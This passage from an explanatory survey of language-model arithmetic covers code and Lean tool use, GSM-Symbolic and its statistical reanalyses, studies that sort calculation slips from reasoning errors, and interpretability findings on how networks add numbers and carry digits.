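| Qwen3.5-27B, Lean | 100 | 95 | 100 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, words | 99 | 97 | 95 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lean | 99 | 96 | 100 | 94 |

On problems with six operations, Qwen3.5-27B's tool gap grew from 8 points with three-digit numbers to 71 points with six-digit numbers. Its Lean score fell by only 3 points, so it could still work out what to calculate. This result is much easier to interpret than the one on GSM-Hard, where PAL's score also dropped.

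DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost far less on the same questions. With six operations, it scored one point higher in words than in Lean for three-digit numbers, and 18 points lower for six-digit numbers. So six-digit arithmetic in written steps isn't beyond language models in general. This is also clear from how the questions were selected, because a language model had solved each one in writing before it was added to the benchmark. For questions with four or more operations, that model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the selection may favor questions that suit DeepSeek's models.

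Liu and Ran turned off both models' "thinking", the long private working they can write before a solution. The models could still write out steps, but more briefly than they often do in normal use. Qwen3.5-27B's score of 21 therefore measures its performance with short written working, and the model might do much better if it could check its multiplications or break them into smaller ones.

### Two slopes

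To summarize how quickly accuracy falls, Liu and Ran use two slopes. If A(d, o) is accuracy with d digits and o operations, the slopes are

digit slope = ∂A/∂d
operation slope = ∂A/∂o

The digit slope is the change in accuracy for each extra digit with the operations fixed, and the operation slope is the change for each extra operation with the digits fixed. Both come from straight lines fitted to the measured scores. The fit for the operation slope covers only two to four operations. Beyond four, some models' accuracy was already close to zero and could barely fall further, so including those scores would have made these models look misleadingly stable.

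They measured these slopes for three sizes of Qwen3, training one copy of each to solve problems in words and another to solve them in Lean. The slopes below are in percentage points:

| Model | Extra digit, words | Extra digit, Lean | Extra operation, words | Extra operation, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −4.1 | −2.8 | −19.4 | −21.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.9 | −2.1 | −16.9 | −12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.1 | +0.8 | −11.4 | −3.3 |

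For the largest model, longer numbers made practically no difference once a computer did the arithmetic. Code also slowed the decline in scores as problems gained more operations, but only for the two larger models. The smallest model's score fell slightly faster with Lean than in words. Between two and four operations, its Lean score dropped from 86.5% to 44.0%, while the share of programs that ran barely changed, from 98.3% to 96.3%. Most of the extra failures therefore came from programs that ran but calculated the wrong thing.

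The two slopes don't fully separate planning from arithmetic when a model works in words. Multiplying two six-digit numbers gives a product of 11 or 12 digits, which may then go into another multiplication. More operations therefore mean larger numbers as well as a longer plan. With Lean, the size of the intermediate results hardly matters, so its operation slope is the better measure of planning.

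Liu and Ran also limited these trained models to 256 tokens for solutions in words, compared with 384 for Lean programs. Six equations with long numbers use up much of 256 tokens, which leaves little room for working out a multiplication digit by digit. Some of the failures in words could be solutions that ran out of tokens, so the slopes probably overstate how fast accuracy has to fall without tools.

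Python helped about as much as Lean on the 500 six-digit questions, where versions of Qwen3-8B scored 38.4% in words, 95.0% in Python and 94.6% in Lean. But code doesn't always help. On DeepMind Mathematics, a set of direct calculations and other short problems, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 85.7% in words and 80.7% in Lean. About a tenth of its Lean programs failed to run.

### The opposite conclusion from the same kind of test

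Changing the numbers can also test reasoning, provided the new numbers are small enough that arithmetic doesn't matter. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested with chain of thought did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% on the original questions to 79.1% on the altered ones, while GPT-4o hardly changed, from 95% to 94.9%.

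Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that the models were matching questions to patterns in their training data instead of reasoning through them. GSM8K is public, so some models may also have seen the original questions and answers during training.

That argument depends on the extra mistakes not being arithmetic errors, and several pieces of evidence support this. The altered questions have more three-digit answers than the originals and fewer one-digit and two-digit ones, but the large majority of answers still have fewer than five digits. When tested on arithmetic alone, Gemma2-9B and Phi3-Medium were almost perfect at adding and subtracting numbers of up to four digits and very good at multiplying and dividing them.

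They also extracted the equations from the solutions written by one version of Gemma2-9B and checked each one. The equations were correct 98.9% of the time on the original questions and 98.3% of the time on the altered ones.

Small differences of this kind add up over a solution, though. If a typical solution has four equations and one mistake spoils the answer, the chance of getting through without a slip is

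0.989⁴ ≈ 95.7% on the original questions
0.983⁴ ≈ 93.4% on the altered ones

That would account for 2.3 points of Gemma2-9B's 7.9-point drop. The assumption of four equations is a guess, and arithmetic errors may not be independent, but they could explain a noticeable part of a drop this small.

Arithmetic slips alone can't explain Gemma2-9B's low accuracy when Mirzadeh and colleagues made the questions longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so 60 minutes cost $31. The longer version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18. The numbers are just as small, but the model answered only 41.8% of questions with two such additions correctly, even though 97.1% of its equations were still correct. At that rate, about 84% of solutions would have no slips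 even if each contained six equations, so the model must mostly have been choosing the wrong calculations.

In the paper's best-known result, many models were misled by irrelevant remarks. When a problem mentioned that five kiwis were smaller than average, for example, they subtracted five from the total. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) retests this result with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, and finds that the drop in accuracy almost vanishes once ambiguous remarks are removed. It concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models.

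### Were the drops real, and were the numbers really no larger?

A score on 100 questions is fairly uncertain, since a model that gets 87 right could easily have got 83 or 90 on another 100 of the same kind. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they tested whether the drops were due to chance. Other researchers objected, and Mirzadeh's team replied that a model that truly understood a question would solve every version of it, so random variation is itself a sign of weak reasoning. The team also conceded that the drops would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

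Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all with openly available weights. They took into account that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × altered + template difficulty

Here "altered" is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question, so b₁ measures the effect of the alteration. This effect was statistically significant for 8 of the 20 models. But testing 20 models at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive on average even if the alteration had no effect. After a correction for this, only phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still showed a significant drop.

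The other models may also have been affected. Eighteen of the other 19 also scored lower on the altered questions, and 100 original questions are too few to detect a drop of 3 or 4 points reliably. The two sets of scores also differ for some models, by as much as 27 points, possibly because the researchers used different versions of the models.

Długosz and colleagues also measured the size of the numbers in each question, by adding up their logarithms:

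γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

For the question about Olivia's bagels, which has $23 and $3 in digits and "five" spelled out, γ is 1.36 + 0.48 = 1.84. Changing the $23 to $15,687 raises it to 4.67. Making any one of the counted numbers ten times larger adds 1. The measure leaves out fractions, decimals, spelled-out numbers and which operations the question needs, so it is only a rough guide to difficulty.

The altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals. The share of numbers below a given size differed by up to 12 percentage points, far more than chance would produce. Mirzadeh and colleagues said the range did not increase significantly, but they examined the digits in answers and intermediate results rather than in the questions.

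When Długosz and colleagues added γ to their statistical model, the effect of the alteration was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For some of those four, however, number size explained little of the drop. In gemma-2b, the alteration multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.42 before the adjustment and by 0.49 after it. The estimate changed little, and it lost significance mainly because it became more uncertain.

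Running programs in Python gives a more direct answer. Here are the scores for phi-2, in percent:

| What phi-2 wrote | Original questions | Altered questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, original prompt | 60.0 | 39.7 | −20.3 |
| Chain of thought, reworded examples | 45.0 | 37.0 | −8.0 |
| Chain of thought, under headings | 63.0 | 46.0 | −17.0 |
| Program, simple layout | 63.0 | 66.6 | +3.6 |
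| Program, under headings | 66.0 | 63.8 | −2.2 |

Phi-2's tool gap with the original chain-of-thought prompt and the simple program was 3 points on the original questions and 27 on the altered ones. Running a program removed the drop, but rearranging the written solution didn't. This model's apparent failure of reasoning was probably mostly a failure of arithmetic, even though the numbers were far smaller than those in GSM-Hard.

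Most of the other seven models fit that explanation less well. In five of them, the drop was no longer significant under any of the new prompts, including the two that used no code. Changing the layout was enough to produce this result, so there is no reason to credit Python.

The effect of number size gives somewhat broader support for the idea that arithmetic was the difficult part. When the models worked in words, larger numbers significantly lowered accuracy for four to six of the eight, depending on the prompt. When they wrote programs, the effect was not significant for any of them. In phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B-Instruct it also became much smaller, as expected if Python had taken over the arithmetic. In gemma-7b-it the effect stayed almost the same size but the estimate became less certain, so larger numbers may have caused that model problems before the calculation stage.

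## Calculation slips and reasoning errors in failed solutions

Larger numbers reveal weak arithmetic only indirectly, through a fall in the score. Researchers can also read the failed solutions and note what went wrong in each, as Gao and colleagues did with 25 pairs of questions. The most useful figure is the share of failures in which a calculation slip is the only thing wrong. A perfect calculator could put those solutions right, but it couldn't rescue one that also follows a wrong plan. This limits what exact arithmetic can add to a score:

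largest possible gain = (1 − accuracy) × share of failures that are pure slips

### A made-up set of 100 failures

Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems, and someone sorts 100 of its failures like this:

| What is wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| Calculation slip only | 20 |
| Reasoning error only | 50 |
| Both, with the slip first | 10 |
| Both, with the reasoning error first | 15 |
| Neither, such as a correct result copied wrongly into the answer | 5 |

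Correcting the arithmetic fixes the 20 solutions in the top row, which are a fifth of the failures. A calculator could therefore raise the score by at most 8 points, to 68%.

The same table gives other figures. Slips appear in 45 of the solutions, which would suggest a gain of 18 points. If every solution with both kinds of error has one of each, there are 125 errors, and 36% of them are slips. Classifying each solution by its first mistake gives 30% slips. These figures are all correct, but only the 20% measures what correct arithmetic alone would fix.

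The 30% matters if the calculator works while the model is still writing. A calculation slip can cause a later reasoning error, for example when a model gets a negative number of apples and abandons a good plan. Supplying the right number immediately might prevent that, but it can't help in the 65 solutions where a reasoning error comes before any slip. A calculator used this way could therefore repair up to 30 of the 100 solutions.

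Luck can break both limits, as it would have with LaMDA's faulty expression for Mike's ping-pong points.

### Repairing the arithmetic

In a repair test, the tester corrects all the arithmetic in a failed solution. If the final answer is then right, the failure counts as purely a calculation slip. This avoids having to judge what kind of mistake the solution contains.

In an early analysis for *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K questions and likewise sorted them by what it would take to fix them. A calculator would have fixed 8%. Another 16% had the right words but a wrong number in an equation, such as 15 × 30 where the question called for 15 × 50, and 22% were missing only one step. The other 54% misunderstood the question or contained steps that didn't follow from one another.

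In the solutions with a wrong number, the model made a reasoning error by choosing the wrong quantity. A calculator would have multiplied 15 by 30 without correcting that choice.

Wei and colleagues also corrected LaMDA's equations with Python, which raised its score from 14.3% to 17.3%. LaMDA had failed on 85.7% of the questions, so the correction fixed about 3.5% of the failures on net, less than half of what the hand count predicts. The hand count is very uncertain, since 8% of 50 is only four solutions, and the software missed some calculations. The same kind of calculator raised Codex's score by 2.3 points, fixing about 6% of its failures.

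### Failures that remain after Python

Chen and colleagues studied the errors that remain when Python does the arithmetic. They examined 198 numerical questions that Codex had answered wrongly using programs. The questions came from TAT-QA, a dataset on the tables and text in financial reports.

| What was wrong | Share of the 198 failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong values, correct logic | 47% |
| Correct values, wrong logic | 33% |
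| Both | 15% |
| Nothing, since the answer seemed correct | 5% |

Wrong values contributed to 62% of Codex's failures and wrong logic to 48%, and better arithmetic wouldn't fix either kind of error.

Chen and colleagues say that wrong values are also common when models reason in words. But they didn't sort the chain-of-thought failures the same way, so we can't tell from their analysis how many calculation slips Python removed. On TAT-QA, programs scored 7.6 percentage points higher than chain of thought, a gain equal to about a fifth of the questions that chain of thought got wrong. Some of that gain may have come from laying out the solution as a program.

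### Sorting solutions by hand

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) introduced Minerva, a family of Google models for mathematics and science. The paper examines 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version solved and the 8-billion-parameter version did not. The smaller model's most common errors were incorrect reasoning (82 cases) and incorrect calculation (70). Another 16 solutions used an incorrect fact.

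Calculation therefore accounts for 35% of the failures in this sample, but the sample isn't typical of the smaller model's mistakes. It leaves out problems that neither model could solve. Those problems probably required ideas the smaller model didn't have, so leaving them out probably raised the calculation share. The sample also uses each model's most common answer over many attempts, so voting had already removed many one-off slips, which probably lowered the share.

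*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida, September 2026) reports a much larger hand analysis, which sorted 583 wrong solutions by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The problems came from MATH, a benchmark that runs from secondary school to early university level. The model wrote out its steps within a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the researchers left out solutions that reached the limit without an answer.

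| Kind of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 185 |
| Knowledge of mathematical concepts | 32 |
| Arithmetic and algebra | 135 |
| Logic and reasoning | 230 |
| Other | 52 |

The error counts add up to 634, more than the 583 solutions, because some solutions contain more than one kind of error. The 135 arithmetic and algebra errors are 21.3% of all errors. Yoshida and colleagues report this share as 23.2%, which is 135 as a percentage of the solutions.

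An ordinary calculator couldn't fix most of these 135. Only 61 are wrong numerical calculations. Another 39 are mistakes in algebra, 31 are miscounts of the elements in a set or range, and 4 are misjudgments of size or order. A calculator could therefore repair at most 61 of the 583 solutions, or about 10%, and fewer if some of the 61 also contain other errors.

One typical reasoning failure occurred on a problem about a friend who has at least 200 eggs and has one left over when packing them in boxes of 12 or in boxes of 13. The model correctly calculated 12 × 13 + 1 = 157 but did not apply the 200-egg minimum. The right answer is 313.

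In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, Boye and Moëll (2025) come closest to directly counting solutions that failed only because of a calculation slip. They gave 50 word problems, most of them new, to eight models, and Boye, an experienced teacher, graded all 400 solutions. The final answer was wrong in 189 solutions, but only 6 of these (about 3%) were correct apart from a small calculation error. Boye also found 21 correct answers with faulty solutions, which ordinary scoring by final answer would have counted as successes.

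### Slips that fit neither class

Mistakes in algebra are hard to classify as calculation slips or reasoning errors. Suppose a model solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 expands the left side as 3x + 12 and gets x = −7 instead of 17. The plan is sound, so this isn't a reasoning error in the usual sense. But using a calculator wouldn't prevent the mistake, because the arithmetic, 5 − 12 = −7, is correct. SymPy would return 17 if the model passed it the original equation.

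Whether a failure counts as repairable depends on the tool. *CritICL* (2026), which lists the ways small models fail, groups sign errors and mistakes in solving equations with arithmetic errors. This grouping makes sense for estimating what algebra software could fix, but it overstates what a calculator could fix.

Even in plain addition, some errors fall on the border between calculation slips and reasoning errors. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) describes a model that was adding 625126 and 542611 digit by digit. For the hundreds, it should have added 1 and 6, but it added 5 and 6. In another failure, an ordinary calculation slip, the model gave 3432 + 17160 + 514800 as 533392 instead of 535392. A calculator that checks each written line would catch the second mistake but not the first, because 5 + 6 = 11 is correct. Neither mistake could happen if the model handed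 the whole addition to the calculator.

### Which mistake to count

When a solution has several mistakes, many researchers record only the first. This rule suits proofs, because anything that rests on a false step is unproven. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) applies it to proofs that language models wrote for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Flawed logic was the most common problem, while the models were generally good at algebra and arithmetic.

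*Physics of Language Models* (2024) studies small models trained on synthetic word problems, for which a program can identify the first wrong quantity in a solution. It traces most mistakes to planning, since the models tried to compute quantities that weren't needed or couldn't yet be computed. The problems use arithmetic modulo 23, in which no number exceeds 22, so there was little opportunity for calculation slips.

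The first-error rule works less well for long solutions. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes software for inspecting a model's written reasoning. One user traced the wrong final answer in a 97-step solution back to the step that caused it. She also saw that errors were unusually common in calculation steps. After some errors, the model expressed doubt about what it had written. A model may go back and correct such errors, so the first mistake in a long solution isn't necessarily the one that caused the wrong answer.

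Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, judge each step as if the earlier ones were correct. If a model has written 13 instead of 12 and then doubles it to get 26, they mark the doubling as correct. This separates new mistakes from inherited ones. But they count steps rather than failed solutions, so their results can't be used directly in the formula for the largest possible gain.

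### Models as judges

Reading hundreds of solutions takes a long time, so researchers often use a language model instead. *Masked Thought* (2024) uses GPT-4 to sort failures into classes adapted from Wei and colleagues. One class is solutions that would have been correct with a calculator.

Model judges also make mistakes. According to *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), some treat a faulty solution as correct, flag correct steps, or give the wrong type or location for an error. Some answer the original question instead of assessing the solution. Any of these mistakes could change the measured share of calculation slips.

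Zhang and Graf measured how well two model judges agreed with a human expert on 70 steps from multiplication problems. They used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most steps are correct, so a judge that approved every step would often agree with the expert. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.737 and GPT-4o scored 0.366. Both scores may be too high because the expert checked the models' labels instead of labeling the steps independently.

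As the judge, o1 found no clear mistakes in three sets of solutions, including its own, although they contained 12 wrong final answers. Zhang and Graf suggest that predicting tokens makes models prone to subtle numerical inaccuracies. That could explain the wrong answers, but a wrong answer to one of these problems requires a mistake somewhere in the solution, so o1 probably missed it.

### Why the shares disagree

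*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as adding, sorting and averaging lists of numbers. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (Golladay and Bani Yaghoub, 2025) gave three models 30 problems from a college competition in Missouri and used expert judgment to sort the errors into 11 types. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) translated AIME questions into nine languages and used Gemini-2.5-Pro to classify the failures of a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Native speakers checked Gemini's classifications.

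| Study | Model | Calculation share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boye and Moëll | Eight models | 3% | 189 wrong answers |
| Wei and colleagues | LaMDA | 8% | 50 wrong solutions |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 10%, or 23% with algebra and counting | 583 wrong solutions |
| Golladay and Bani Yaghoub | GPT-4o-mini | 5% | About 41 errors |
| Golladay and Bani Yaghoub | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 11% | About 17 errors |
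| Golladay and Bani Yaghoub | DeepSeek-V3 | 30% | About 10 errors |
| Barua and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | At most 30% | Errors when reasoning in English |
| *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* | Minerva 8B | 35% | 201 selected failures |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Reasoning models | 47% | Errors on basic tasks |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the 47%. Adding up a list of numbers requires almost no planning, so there are few reasoning errors to make. Srivastava and colleagues also report this share without a sample size or labeling method, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. For the standard models, they instead emphasize that 31% of errors were correct answers in the wrong format.

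Zhang and Graf also chose tasks that models were likely to get wrong, including multiplying two five-digit numbers. They found that procedural errors were the most frequent, but this class includes copying mistakes and slips in algebra as well as arithmetic. Boye and Moëll, by contrast, left out complicated sums and integrals. Many of their problems depend on picturing a physical situation or finding a strategy, which creates more opportunities for reasoning errors.

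Calculation errors can also make up a larger share of a model's errors because the model reasons better. Golladay and Bani Yaghoub give only percentages, but these fit 2 calculation errors and about 39 others for GPT-4o-mini, 2 and about 15 for Gemini-2.0-Flash, and 3 and about 7 for DeepSeek-V3. The calculation share ranges from 5% to 30%, although the models' counts of calculation errors differ by at most one. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest share mainly because it made so few other errors.

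Dividing the number of slips by the number of problems attempted avoids this effect. Yoshida and colleagues found 61 numerical errors in a test of 5,000 problems, so a calculator could have added at most about 1.2 percentage points to Llama's score on the solutions they considered. Including algebra and counting errors raises the limit to 2.7 points. Boye and Moëll found 6 pure calculation slips in 400 answers, which is equivalent to 1.5 points.

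Barua and colleagues show that reasoning errors can make up a smaller share of a model's failures even when its reasoning hasn't improved. These errors made up 47.6% of failures when the model reasoned in English and 34.4% when it reasoned in the language of the question. The share fell because failures to produce a proper answer, such as endless repetition, rose from 0.7% to 11.3% and took up more of the total.

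All these limits assume that the model uses its calculator perfectly. When Srivastava and colleagues gave models a calculator and ways to run code, accuracy rose by 2 to 30 points, but the models still failed even on some basic tasks. Smaller models often chose the wrong tool or wrote incomplete expressions, such as one that ended in a multiplication sign.

An interpreter can also fix failures that a calculator can't. In one of Boye and Moëll's problems, someone writes the prime numbers in six columns, reversing direction on every other row, and adds up each column after each new row. The task is to find when the third column first has the largest total. This happens after 83 rows, but every model concluded from the first few rows that it never would. Correcting their arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because they stopped calculating too early. Boye and Moëll think a short program may be the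 only practical way to find the answer, but none of the models tried to write one.

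## How a network does arithmetic in a single pass

Two models can get the same sum wrong for different reasons, and their scores don't show why. To find the reasons, researchers have mostly had a model answer without writing out steps, then changed its internal activity to see whether the answer changes. The results are also relevant to chain of thought, because the model must still work out each small written step, such as "93 + 39 = 132", directly.

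### How numbers become tokens

Some models read a number one digit at a time and others read it in chunks. According to *Tokenization counts* (2024), LLaMA and PaLM used single digits, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left and leaves any remainder at the end, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 12345 becomes 123 and 45. The token 123 stands for 1,230,000 in the first number and 12,300 in the second, so the network has to take the length of the whole number into account to interpret it correctly.

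Writing a number with commas, as in 1,234,567, groups its digits from the right. *Tokenization counts* found that this greatly improved the arithmetic of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The problems were the same, so some of the mistakes made without commas came from how the digits were grouped.

### The first digit can depend on the last

On paper, people add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A language model writes the leftmost digit first. In 147 + 255 = 402, the answer's first digit depends on a carry from the tens column. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, which produces a carry only if another carry arrives from the units. One does, because 7 + 5 = 12, but the network has to compute both carries in the same pass that produces the first digit.

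Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. That is enough for 147 + 293, where the tens add up to 13 and produce a carry whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units and the model has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4. Of the 19 possible sums of two digits, only 9 is ambiguous, and a guess is right half the time, so they predict that the first digit will be right in (18 + 0.5) ÷ 19 = 97.4% of cases. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma-7B got 97.1% and Mistral-7B 94.6%.

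The match is less exact than it looks, because the 19 sums aren't equally common. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so the predicted accuracy should be about 95%. With an example in the prompt, Gemma got 98.0% and Mistral 97.5%, which suggests that these models sometimes use information from slightly beyond the next column.

The location of the errors is better evidence. Baeumel and colleagues built sets of 100 problems for different kinds of carry, and both models struggled mainly when the tens digits added up to 9. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a quantity from a network's vectors. When Mistral and Gemma were about to write the hundreds digit, a probe could read the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In Llama-3, which writes 402 as one token, probes could read all three digits.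 A probe can show that information is present, but researchers have to intervene in the network's computation to show that the network uses it.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025 with their own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of "features" that each respond to a recognizable pattern. They then traced which features led to the answer 95.

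They found two main paths working in parallel. One estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Of the numbers close to 92, only 95 ends in 5. The second path works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and no separate step carries the 1. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

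To test the causal claim, the researchers reversed the activity of the features for "ends in 6". This changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. Suppressing the rough-size features changed the size of the sum but didn't affect the last-digit path. The network also uses the feature for 6 + 9 outside explicit addition problems. The feature was active in ordinary text, including astronomical tables and journal citations, and replacing it with the one for 9 + 9 changed a predicted publication year from 1995 to 1998.

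The account is still incomplete. The substitute's outputs differed from the real network's by about 22% on a standard measure of error. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that doubling the 6 would have given, so the result of 98 may be partly luck.

### Rules of thumb in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J answer questions such as 226 − 68. They mainly used activation patching, which involves running a model on one question, replacing part of its internal activity with activity from another question, such as 21 + 17, and measuring how much the answer shifts. This identified a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the models' ability to answer these questions.

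In Llama3-8B, the circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score the network gives the correct answer. Probes could read the answer from about layer 16 of 32 onward. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) also finds that the network starts writing the result of a three-digit addition near layer 16. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

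Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. No single neuron computes that 226 − 68 is 158. Each rule that fits raises the scores of 158 and other numbers a little, and 158 ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues, who call this a "bag of heuristics", matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules.

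Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the questions it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still contributed to the right answer. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to a question lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that didn't.

They also compared 50 questions that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed questions had more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of rules probably didn't cause the errors. But together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. This suggests that the procedure is present but too weak, at least for sums whose answer is a single token. The 96% was measured on questions that the model had answered correctly, so it is weak evidence about the failures.

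### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how networks store numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, they could describe much of the vector for a number a with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places the number on a line according to its size. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle that repeats every T steps, and the line and a circle together form a helix. On the circle with T = 10, for example, 6, 36 and 96 share a position because they all end in 6.

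On this account, a network adds numbers by moving around circles, as one adds hours on a clock. For 36 + 59, it moves 6 steps around the circle with ten positions and then 9 more, ending at 5, the last digit of 95. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the helices for the two numbers to the last position, feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into a token.

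Patching in only the fitted helix for the first number had 86% of the effect of patching in the full vector. Patching in a polynomial with as many terms had 37%. Removing the helix from the vector did about as much harm as removing the whole vector. But the fit for the sum was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, and the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices.

A line alone would be too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one almost perfectly to GPT-J's representations of numbers (R² = 0.997). For sums below 100, adding along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

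Kantamneni and Tegmark call the mechanism they found an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues argue that the models don't use one. They disagree partly about how to describe what the models do, since both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia, and a neuron whose activation repeats every ten numbers can also be described as a rule about last digits. Both accounts resemble the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

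Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, find that different model families represent numbers with nearly the same wave-like pattern, and report that strengthening it can reduce arithmetic errors. But *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found one model, OLMo 2 32B, that departs from the pattern. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that networks also treat digits separately, with different groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. They could change one chosen digit of an answer by intervening on its group.

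### Carries as a matter of degree

Most of this work concerns short sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B, which reads single digits, add three 10-digit numbers. They suggest that the network estimates each carry as a continuous quantity:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, Φ is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40. For 147 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, just above the 1 needed for a carry.

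If the network's estimate is slightly off, it will go wrong mainly when Φ is close to a whole number. With normally distributed noise of size σ, and δ for the part of Φ after the decimal point,

P(wrong carry) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Wen and colleagues fitted this curve to Qwen3-4B's mistakes and got σ ≈ 0.05 with an R² of 0.80. At that noise level, the carry in 147 + 255 would fail about 34% of the time and the carry in 147 + 293 almost never. This would also explain how a model could beat one-column lookahead. When the next column adds up to 9, Φ can be anywhere from 0.90 to nearly 1.10, and only the values near 1 are hard.

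To test the idea, Wen and colleagues pushed the network's final vectors along the direction from one carry to the next. Cases near a threshold switched to a different digit after a push of 0.1 to 0.3, while typical correct cases needed about 0.5. They also used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the network's vectors, then rebuilt the answer from these readings and got 86.7% of digits right. Supplying the true column sum raised this to 90.5%, and supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%. The vectors therefore encode the carry less accurately than the column sum, though they contain most of the information about it.

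A network can also learn to store its carries more explicitly. Satariyan and colleagues trained a small multiplication model with spaces between the digits, and the vector at each space encodes the carry into the digit after it.

### Predicted mistakes and recorded ones

If the last-digit path works and the rough-size path doesn't, wrong answers should typically be off by exactly 10. For 36 + 59, a rough estimate of 88 instead of 92 would make 85 the closest number ending in 5, rather than 95. In GPT-J, 45.7% of wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these mistakes weren't significantly more common when adding the units required a carry. They conclude that the error arises when the model turns the sum's helix into a token.

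In longer answers, the same mechanisms should produce the correct approximate size and last digit more often than the correct middle digits. One error mentioned earlier, 533392 instead of 535392, fits this pattern because only the third digit is wrong. Codex's discounted price fits only partly, since it was close in size but its last digits were wrong.

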